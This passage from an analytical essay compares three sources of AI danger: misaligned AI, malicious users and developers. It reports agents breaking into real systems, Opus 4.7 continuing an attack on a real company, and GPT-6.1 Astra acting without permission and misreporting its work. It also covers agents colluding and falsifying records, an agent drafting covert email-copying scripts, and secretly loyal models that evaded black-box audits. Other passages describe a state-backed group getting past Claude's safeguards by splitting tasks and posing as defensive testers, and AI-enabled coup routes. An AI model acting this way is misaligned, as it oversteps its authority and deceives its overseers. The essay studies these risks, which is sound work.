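| Internal research model | 1 | Yes, late in the run | Stopped |

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves once it knows it has reached a real system. Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs where that happened. The newest model stopped, which is encouraging, although Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

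In September OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model would push ahead without asking permission, sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe, and was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. OpenAI found these faults in its own tests, and a company has little reason to invent faults in a product it wants to sell. The model was also intended for ordinary customers, whereas many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release.

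In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reported in October on further incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI did not discover or disclose two of them, which it rated "critical", until months later. In November, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI revealed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. If so, training meant to protect users from attackers had caused a model to misbehave.

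People regained control in the July incidents, which suggests that correction is still possible, but they were slow to notice the problem. According to Hindustan Times, the Hugging Face intrusion took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered suspicious activity on 19 July. Anthropic found its incidents in late July, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

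### Whether the agents had aims of their own

The incidents show that capable agents can do serious things nobody asked for, sometimes after recognising that they have gone beyond their task. This doesn't mean the agents had lasting aims, since those in the Hugging Face attack were mostly trying to pass a test, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought that within another six months agents could probably keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then recruit more capable models and gradually take control of the company's work.

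Cotra's most interesting evidence is about cooperation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and agents often helped others when this did not particularly benefit their own task. They also tried to falsify the records of their work. A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete the task and found communication and concealment useful.

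This explanation accounts for the concealment better than for the sacrifices. An agent that cares only about its own score shouldn't risk it to help a stranger. But the agents shared a problem, and a cheat that worked for one would work for many, so they may have been pursuing the assigned goal on behalf of the group. That would be strange and dangerous, but it wouldn't require a goal that lasts beyond the test. Cotra's "50%" is an impression of how far the behaviour had moved, not a probability.

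If agents mainly pursue assigned tasks too hard, developers might make a lot of progress by training them to respect limits and ask permission. But an agent with a lasting hidden aim could learn to behave as trained while keeping the aim, so researchers would need ways to detect aims that don't show in its behaviour.

The August investigation was better suited to finding out what the agents did than why their training had made them do it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to analyse it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks that to find the causes, outsiders would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for signs of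 earlier incidents. METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

### Careless developers

One objection is that these incidents happened because the companies were careless. Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that surrounds a model. In OpenAI's test, some agents had tasks that were impossible to complete because of unintended faults. Another reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI hadn't used machines with no connection to the internet or to one another.

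Supporters of this focus reply that carelessness gave the models an opportunity but doesn't explain what they did with it. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the systems belonged to a real company. Anthropic thinks the lengths Mythos 5 went to were "short of ideal behavior", whatever the model believed about its surroundings. Companies will make more mistakes, and a model isn't very safe if its safety depends on its developer making none. A badly sealed test also doesn't explain GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of going ahead without permission.

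This answers the claim that the incidents have nothing to do with alignment, but it doesn't show that alignment research is the best response to them. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have stopped Claude from going online, and writing them takes much less work than developing a new training method. The incidents also support rules requiring companies to test their models safely. Carelessness alone does not count as a developer threat, but a company that knew the danger and accepted it would come close to what Critch and Russell call wilful indifference.

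### Obedient machines for autocrats

A ruler who wants to replace police officers and officials with AI agents needs agents that obey. Human staff can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly, but a well-aligned agent might do none of these things. Better alignment could therefore reduce the threat of misalignment but increase the threat of misuse, which is the idea behind formal models of this trade-off.

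Defenders of this priority can answer that unreliable AI is a poor safeguard against tyranny. A ruler might deploy it anyway, and everyone else would then face both the ruler and the AI's mistakes. The training methods used to make AI reliable could also teach an agent to refuse unlawful orders.

Whether anyone uses them that way depends on who controls the training. If the ruler controls it, or can compel the company that does, the second answer fails. The first answer still holds, but it shows only that a good outcome needs steerable AI. A good outcome also needs limits on the people who steer it. If reliable agents arrive before those limits exist, solving the technical problem first could make the political one harder. Someone who wants most researchers to concentrate on misalignment has to believe either that the work on limits can wait or that enough other people are doing it.

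### Alignment research that sells products

Much of the work called alignment also improves products. Training with human feedback, the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' collection of company papers, is a large part of what makes a chatbot pleasant to use. Companies would pay for much of this work even if they had no concern about catastrophe, so an independent researcher who joins in may add little.

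Research that benefits a company commercially can also improve safety. A coding agent that lies about what it has done, for example, is both a bad product and a dangerous one. But safety and usefulness can also conflict, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. In a report carried by Mint, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", where the model gives up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but worse at staying within its limits. OpenAI gave up a launch over this, so commercial benefit was evidently not the only reason for its safety standard.

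Customers push companies to fix the faults they notice. They put much less pressure on companies to find a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test, or an internal agent that is secretly sabotaging the next model's training. The argument for putting misalignment first is therefore much stronger for work on scheming, control and model organisms, which makes up about 2 per cent of conference safety papers, than for alignment research as a whole. Someone could fully accept this argument and still want fewer papers on making chatbots agreeable.

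## The case for more work on malicious users

Some people think AI safety research should pay more attention to malicious users, partly because nobody doubts that such users exist. Swindlers, hackers and terrorists certainly have lasting aims of their own, while researchers disagree about whether AI agents do. A capable model can give these people skills they lack, or do in an hour what would take them weeks. A model can help them without being misaligned, and a perfectly obedient one would help them more.

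### A complaint from 2018

The argument for more work on malicious users predates ChatGPT. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that people had paid less attention to malicious uses of AI than to unintentional harm, such as biased algorithms. They described AI safety as a field concerned with unintended harm. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, was one of the paper's 26 authors.

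"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that AI would make attacks easier, so that more people could carry them out, more often and against more victims. One example was spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message tailored to one person. Without AI, the criminal has to choose between sending a crude message to millions of people and a convincing one to a few, but a model can write convincing messages by the thousand.

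Brundage and colleagues limited their report to technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and to cases in which a person or organisation sets out to undermine someone else's security. They left out mass unemployment, races in which competing developers neglect safety, and conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons react too fast. They called these threats "real, important, and urgent", but didn't compare them with misuse. So the report supports the claim that misuse had received too little attention, but not the stronger claim that it deserved more attention than every other threat.

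Research on malicious use has included states from the beginning. Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and they worried about surveillance and propaganda, especially in authoritarian states.

The complaint is out of date as a description of the field, since about a third of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences now deal with malicious users. Anyone who wants more such work has to argue that a third is too little, or that the papers address the wrong kinds of misuse.

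### Reported harms and predicted risks

One way to look for a shortfall is to compare harms that have happened with the risks experts write about. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using three sources.

For the views of developers, they took about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. A model card is a document in which developers describe a model they have posted, ideally including its risks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the cards. For the views of researchers, they used 967 risks from an early edition of the MIT Risk Repository, the database described in *The AI risk repository*. For actual harms, they used 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, in which volunteers collect news reports of harm involving AI. They then sorted everything into the repository's seven categories. Five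 of them were as follows:

| Category | Incidents | Researchers' risks | Developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | under 2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | under 1% |

The remaining two categories are discrimination and toxic content, and technical failures. Together they account for about half of the incidents and four fifths of the risks that developers mention. Technical failures include cases of AI systems pursuing their own goals, which make up less than 1 per cent of incidents. On these figures, malicious use has caused more than twenty times as many reported incidents as misaligned goals.

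Rao and colleagues concluded that both groups of experts overlook malicious use, probably because it depends on human behaviour that is hard to predict. They were less critical of researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm, even though it is far greater than the number of incidents would suggest. They regarded this interest as forward-looking because such harm develops slowly and rarely makes the news.

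### Problems with the comparison

A researcher who warns that criminals will use deepfakes for fraud adds one entry to the repository of risks, however common the fraud becomes, but each reported case can add another entry to the list of incidents. A subject's share of the repository also depends on how finely researchers divide that subject. Fraud could therefore make up a small share of the risks and a large share of the incidents even if researchers were giving it the attention it deserved.

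The labelling may also have widened the gap. People sorted the repository's risks, whereas GPT-4o sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tried GPT-4o on the repository, it agreed with the human labels 83 per cent of the time. Its most common mistake was to label risks as malicious use when people had put them elsewhere, which it did with 32 of the 967 risks, or about 3 per cent. If GPT-4o did the same with the incidents, this could explain more than half of the five-point gap between incidents and researchers' risks, unless mistakes in the other direction cancelled it out. Rao and colleagues point out that the categories overlap, so some of these labels were defensible.

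The developers' figure has a different weakness, because most developers wrote nothing about risks. Only 14 per cent of the cards had a section on risks, and 85 per cent of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. Many of the rest were copies of one another. Copying doesn't explain the low figure, since malicious use still accounts for 4 per cent of the risks once duplicates are removed. But these developers include individuals who post small models with no obvious criminal use, so the figure is a poor guide to what large AI companies worry about.

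The incidents come from news reports up to January 2025, so they include none of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. They also exclude anything nobody noticed, such as a model successfully hiding its aims. And the number of incidents doesn't measure how bad they were. A pandemic that someone started with the help of AI would count as one incident, the same as a fake video of a congressman.

### Mostly fraud

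The repository divides malicious use, which makes up the 22 per cent, into three kinds, and its April 2025 edition gives the share of researchers' risks in each.

| Kind of malicious use | Share of incidents | Share of researchers' risks, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 15% | 5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 7% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | close to none | 5% |

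Fraud accounts for the whole shortfall in research on malicious users. In one incident, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Researchers mention cyberattacks and weapons far more often than the number of incidents alone would justify, which is reasonable if they are thinking about severity. The incident data therefore support more work on fraud but not on biological weapons, which needs an argument about rare disasters.

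The disinformation and surveillance heading also mixes users with states. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's website, describes the whole category as misuse by "bad actors". The heading covers malicious surveillance and automated censorship, so it groups state censorship with a private company that sells fake followers. Even if governments had caused every incident under that heading, fraud and manipulation would still make up 15 per cent of the total. Malicious users therefore remain a major source of reported harm, though 22 per cent may overstate their share.

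The repository has grown a good deal since Rao and colleagues used it. The April 2025 edition of *The AI risk repository* contained 1,612 risks from 65 publications and attributed 39 per cent of them to human decisions, 41 per cent to AI systems and 20 per cent to neither or to an unclear cause. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the fourth version added nine publications and about 200 risks in December 2025. The latest edition, from March 2026, contains 1,725 risks from 74 publications. It attributes 21 per cent of them to neither or to an unclear cause, so the combined share of humans and AI has hardly changed.

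Human causes include careless engineers, and AI causes include chatbots that give wrong answers, so an almost even split between the two doesn't mean that researchers divide their attention evenly between misuse and misalignment. The narrower headings are more informative. People who draw up lists of AI risks evidently do think about malicious actors, who accounted for 16 per cent of the risks in the April 2025 edition and appeared in 71 per cent of the publications. AI pursuing its own goals accounted for 7 per cent of the risks and appeared in 48 per cent of the publications.

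### What experts fear most

Severity is harder to measure than frequency, and estimates of it for disasters that haven't happened rest mostly on judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

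The experts considered the repository's 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. For each risk in their own area of expertise, they estimated how likely the harm was to reach each of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would take no new measures against AI risks, then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. These are the average estimates for five of the risks:

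| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own area. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent) and disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1 per cent). Fraud was not among the top five concerns or the five risks that the experts rated most severe.

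This is limited support for giving priority to malicious use. The 95 per cent confidence interval for cyberattacks and weapons runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, which easily includes the estimate for misaligned AI. "Dangerous capabilities" supports both sides, since the definition covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that cyberattacks and weapons include national programmes for autonomous weapons as well as individuals who misuse a chatbot, so the estimate combines concern about armies with concern about terrorists.

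There is more reason to doubt the experts' absolute estimates than their ranking of the risks. They put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher estimates for extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. If these biases inflated all the estimates about equally, they would affect the ranking less, but nobody knows whether they did.

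Ranking dangers is also different from ranking research topics. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. The expected benefit of pragmatic measures is similar for several risks: nine percentage points for cyberattacks and weapons, eight for misaligned AI and seven for power centralisation. Those differences are too small to settle where a researcher should work, especially since a risk with a higher starting estimate can fall further.

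### The attackers in company policies

The large AI companies have already made misuse central to their safety policies. These policies typically say which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, compared the policies of twelve developers as they stood in April 2026. Zhang extracted every description of an attacker who might use a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These are some of them:

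| Developer | Attacker seeking weapons | Attacker in cyberspace |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled person, for instance with undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; for new kinds of weapon, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | None described |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
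| Magic | A malicious non-expert or expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skills, up to well-resourced groups with high skills | None described, but expert teams serve as a yardstick |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background, experts, terrorists | People acting alone, professional hackers |

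Zhang looked only for descriptions of people who might misuse a model to make weapons or attack computers. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either area. None of the descriptions Zhang collected refers to the developer's own management, which isn't surprising given the scope of the search.

Vague descriptions of attackers cause practical problems because every safety test assumes something about the attacker. Suppose a model writes working attack code in one attempt out of 50. It will usually produce no working code in a test that allows five attempts, but will usually produce some in a test that allows a hundred. Which result matters depends on whether the attacker can make a hundred attempts and recognise the one that works. Zhang proposes that developers specify six things about the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment,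 money and time.

This research is modest, and companies have the means and commercial reasons to do much of it without outside help. However, they judge their own models against attackers they defined themselves. An outsider could usefully check whether those attackers resemble real ones.

### A state as a customer

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a case of misuse much more serious than most of those in the incident data. It said that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations worldwide, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, with people intervening at only a few important decisions. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked innocent separately, and by telling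 Claude that it was running defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm.

The attackers worked for a state, but to Anthropic they were customers who broke the rules, so the case counts as misuse. Anthropic could investigate them and close their accounts, as it would with a criminal gang. If they had used a model from a developer controlled by the same government, closing their accounts would not have been a realistic defence.

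Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that AI would take over the labour in cyberattacks, and this campaign is a fairly clear example. But the attribution to China and the estimate of how much work the AI did come from Anthropic. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output.

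The campaign does not seem to have changed how Anthropic's policies describe attackers. Five months later, Zhang found that the policies described people who might seek weapons, but not people who might carry out cyberattacks.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The main worry about biological weapons is that AI could enable people without training to do what now requires experts. Models are good at answering the relevant questions. Zhang describes a March 2026 study in which researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave biosecurity questions to novices. Those who could use several leading AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only ordinary internet search.

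Making a virus takes more than correct answers, though. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices carry out laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other could use only the internet. Of the people with AI, 5.2 per cent (about four of 77) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five of 76) of those without it.

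The result is good evidence that these models did not turn novices into competent virologists. If AI had enabled even a quarter of the novices who used it to finish, about 19 of them would have done so. The result is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. If ten people with AI had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference could still have been due to chance. People with AI also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could be due to chance too.

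The trial and the study of biosecurity questions used models of roughly the same generation, so the models' age is unlikely to explain why the results differ so much. A more likely explanation is that a novice who knows the right procedure can still contaminate a sample or handle cells badly. If so, written tests overstate how much a model adds to the danger from untrained people, which is a reason to doubt claims about biological weapons that rest only on such tests.

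The trial can't show how much newer models help. They might explain procedures better or diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, and either could matter more in a laboratory than extra knowledge. The trial also doesn't apply to trained scientists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from advice. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. That is weaker than finding that the model could help, but the concern was about people quite unlike the novices in the trial.

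The trial is worth repeating with current models, preferably on a larger scale. If about 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need more than 600 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Measuring how far each person gets would be cheaper than counting only those who finish.

Cyberattacks don't require laboratory work, and an agent that can write code can also run it, see what went wrong and try again. There is therefore less reason to expect the gap between knowledge and practice seen in the trial. The evidence of danger is also stronger for cyberattacks than for biology, because the espionage campaign involved real targets.

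### Models that anyone can download

Much of the work on misuse assumes that a company runs the model and can watch how people use it. But anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and the developer can't monitor those users, update the filters or take the model back.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Zhang cites. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Yet Zhang found that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely published no description of the attackers they were worried about.

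If the delay stays this short, safeguards on closed models mostly postpone misuse. A year could be valuable if people used it to fix software flaws that the next open-weight model could exploit, or to make banks better at recognising deepfakes. Researchers could also look for safeguards that survive retraining. These subjects deserve extra attention more than another method of getting a chatbot to break its rules. There are already hundreds of papers on such methods, while the conference classification has no category for fraud.

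## The case that AI developers are a neglected threat

The safeguards that companies build against malicious users don't restrain the companies themselves. A company can retrain its model, switch off the filters and keep the best version for its own staff. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people with this much control over advanced AI could use it to take over a country.

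"AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as planning strategy, designing weapons and hacking. The paper acknowledges that AI would have to become far more capable than it was then to reach that level, but argues that this is likely enough to prepare for. It identifies the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the greatest danger, so only part of its argument is about developers.

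### Three things that would make a coup easier

People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and either group may refuse. In the AXRP podcast episode *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentioned a military coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the country returned to a more democratic government.

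Forethought identifies three ways AI could weaken this check: a workforce of AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI.

An AI company could end up with a loyal workforce without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, a company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and tells it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also ask for ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out legal requests that a human engineer might refuse on principle, which could include making the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive.

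Secret loyalties could spread from one model to the next, just as misalignment could. An AI company might eventually sell a secretly loyal model to an army. The army's tests might come too late, since models inside the company could already be working to make sure it passed.

Forethought conceded in 2025 that it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the training would take a lot of technical work. It expects this to get easier as AI takes over the work from people who might reveal it. AI has begun to take over technical work at Anthropic, although people there still approve the major decisions.

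A small group with exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else's would be dangerous even if no government or army had deployed AI widely. It could outmanoeuvre political opponents or develop weapons in secret. If armies did rely on autonomous weapons, the group might hack them. A forum essay, *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, argues that Anthropic's Mythos model, which finds and exploits software flaws by itself, makes the hacking route seem much closer. But that route also requires armies to have deployed many fully autonomous weapons, and advances in hacking won't cause them to do so.

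A plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army to seize power. Davidson relies on a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which holds that soldiers mostly want to avoid bloodshed and to end up on the winning side. A plotter therefore has to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded, for instance by announcing it on captured radio stations. In 1967 just 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if a tenth of an army's robots were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

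### The comparison with AI takeover

Davidson drew a close parallel between such a coup and a takeover by misaligned AI. In both his scenario and the usual account of misalignment, people build superhuman AI and it takes power. In a coup, it does so for the small group that controls it, rather than because it wants power for itself. He called the risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected".

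An AI system that could take over a country for its own purposes could presumably also do so on someone's orders. This is good evidence that a takeover by an AI system and a takeover by its developer require similar abilities, but it doesn't make them equally likely. A chief executive has a fortune and a reputation to lose, and may not want to rule a country. On the other hand, there are many historical examples of people seizing power and none of AI systems doing so.

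The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed thought power centralisation was about as likely to cause a catastrophe as AI pursuing its own goals. This gives some support to the claim of "comparable in importance", although power centralisation isn't limited to coups or to companies.

Davidson thinks the case for working to prevent coups would hold even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on the problem. This is less convincing if a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover. A ruler with no competitors could develop AI slowly, and someone who thought an AI takeover both likely and ten times worse might even welcome a human one. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers a version of this objection. It replies that the struggle to become the only developer could make everyone more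 reckless, and that there are other ways to reduce the danger from AI. It doesn't settle which effect is larger.

### Power that nobody outside can see

When a company releases a model, outsiders can test it and form some idea of what the company can do, but they cannot test a model that the company uses only internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examined the possible consequences in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Most of them work at Apollo Research, the organisation that warned about misaligned agents tampering with their successors.

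"Privileged access" here means being able to use a model before its public release. The whole company might have it, or a few teams, or only the chief executive. The smaller the group, the fewer people could notice abuse. An internal model may also lack the safeguards of the public one. For example, companies make "helpful-only" models for research, which comply with every request, including harmful ones.

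GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. How much such a delay matters depends on how fast AI improves. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the same result takes a third of the computing power. They then suppose that a company uses AI to triple this rate, making its algorithms nine times as efficient each year. Since 9^0.5 = 3, the company would make a year's normal progress in six months. A six-month delay would then hide twice as much progress as it does now.

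The tripling is an assumption. But outsiders would find this kind of progress hard to spot, because it comes from better software and doesn't require enormous new data centres. The company's leaders could use the hidden model to write propaganda, find people's weaknesses or plan a takeover. They would need few human helpers, so there would be fewer people to report them and fewer documents to leak.

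This argument is mostly about what could happen, since there is little public information about how companies use their models internally. Stix and colleagues found no evidence of an executive misusing a model in this way. This isn't very reassuring, though, because outsiders would have had little chance of finding any.

Colleagues might not notice either. Anthropic's staff, for example, read only a tiny fraction of the AI activity that the company's monitors flag. Stix and colleagues recommend rules on who may use internal models and for what, enforced by a dedicated team and a supervisory board. These measures would help against an ambitious engineer, but less against a chief executive who could appoint or dissolve the board, unless someone outside the company also received information about how the models are used.

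### Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump

There is already one reported case of a model favouring the head of the company that made it. Chatbots usually receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. According to Stix and colleagues, it emerged in 2025 that the system prompt for Grok 3, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had at one point included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation". An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this.

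If the account is right, someone at xAI could use a single sentence to bias the answers of a model already in use. The account doesn't establish that Musk asked for the sentence or knew about it. An employee acting alone could have written it, so the claim that Musk used the chatbot to protect himself is an inference.

The instruction was also much cruder than a secret loyalty. Anyone who obtained the system prompt could read it, and it didn't require Grok to plan or hide anything. If a company trained the same preference into a model, a journalist couldn't find it by reading the system prompt.

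### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

Experiments on this question are very recent. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first models with "narrow" secret loyalties, which show only in particular circumstances. They trained small open-weight models to favour one politician. When a user already held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

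After training, the three main models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of suitable test conversations, but at most once in 100 conversations about other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger then acted as auditors who could talk to the models but not look inside them. They tried five techniques, such as asking a model directly about its loyalties or writing the start of its answer for it. Some auditors knew only that a model might have a hidden aim, while others knew that it might be secretly loyal, or even which circumstances would trigger the loyalty. None detected the secret loyalty in 3,150 attempts on seven models.

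Auditors who knew which politician to ask about did better, but still succeeded in only about 5 per cent of attempts on four of the models. On the other three, whose harmful training examples had been mixed with many more harmless ones, they succeeded in less than 1 per cent of attempts. An auditor could test every combination of possible beneficiary and circumstance, but with 100 of each and 20 conversations per combination, the audit would take 200,000 conversations.

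These results may make secret loyalties look harder to find than they are, because the loyalty often failed to appear in the audits. Even when an automated auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, the three main models showed it in only 40 to 50 per cent of conversations. A loyalty that rarely appears is hard to detect, but it is also less useful to the person who planted it. The smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations before the training and 40 per cent after it, so an auditor could wrongly flag a model that has no secret loyalty.

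Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each set of training data and asked another AI model to rate how worrying each one was. The table shows how many received the highest rating. The last column shows the number of harmful examples expected in 100 conversations, based on their percentage in the training data.

| Share of harmful examples in the data | Conversations with the highest rating | Actually harmful | Harmful ones to expect among 100 |
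|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | about 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | about 3 |

The monitor probably missed at least half of the harmful conversations, but an auditor needs to find only one to start an investigation. But the numbers are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could create training data that looks innocent.

They didn't test methods that examine a model's internal workings. *AI Integrity* recommends combining such methods with audits of the training data, because they often detect backdoors that conversations miss, but it notes that attackers could design backdoors to evade them. Both approaches need material that the company controls. An honest company that fears a disloyal employee can give auditors everything, but a dishonest one could give them a cleaned-up copy of the data.

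Research relevant to the threat from developers doesn't always mention developers. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing techniques on models with 14 hidden behaviours, including expressing scepticism about AI regulation, which a company might well want its model to do. But the paper describes this as alignment auditing, so someone counting papers by threat would probably put it under model misbehaviour.

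### Rules that the company must obey too

Companies often write model specs, documents that describe how their models should behave. Forethought wants these specs to forbid models from helping with a coup, whoever asks. A general rule to obey the law wouldn't be enough, because some of the early steps might be legal, as in the scenario about the senior engineers. So Forethought also wants a specific rule that AI systems doing research must refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security.

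Such a rule would restore some of the protection that a reluctant engineer provides now. But the company writes the rule and trains the model to follow it, so it can also train another model without it, such as a helpful-only model. The rule can bind the company's leaders only if it covers the models used internally and someone the leaders can't dismiss is able to check that it does.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many protections, but argues that some, such as government oversight or contract terms that the software itself enforces, are harder to remove. It also thinks that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so protections could work by preventing that opportunity. This second argument seems right for someone who drifts into abusing power, but not for someone who has planned it for years.

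### A few dozen people

80,000 Hours knows of only "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" who work on reducing the risk of extreme power concentration caused by AI, and even fewer who do so full time. It names six organisations that have studied the problem or shown interest in it. As of September 2025, it knew of just one public round of grants, worth $4 million.

Rose Hadshar wrote the guide and co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, so this isn't independent confirmation of Forethought's claim. But people who work on a rare subject are the most likely to know who else does. The estimate covers governments as well as companies, so the number who study developers must be smaller. The estimate also leaves out the many people in law, politics and civil society who try to limit concentrated power in general.

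The threat from AI developers is probably "much more neglected" than AI takeover, as Davidson says, but the gap is much smaller than a comparison with the whole safety field suggests. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026, most of which presumably had several authors, but most safety papers aren't about takeover. The subjects closest to it (scheming, control and model organisms) had only 48 papers at these conferences from 2019 to 2026. If each paper had five authors and nobody wrote two, that would be 240 people. This is still several times the few dozen people who work on the threat from developers, and it excludes everyone who publishes elsewhere.

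The timing of the experiments also supports the claim. Forethought called for audits of secret loyalties in April 2025, and the first models that researchers could use to test such audits appeared more than a year later, in May 2026.

### Would competition prevent it?

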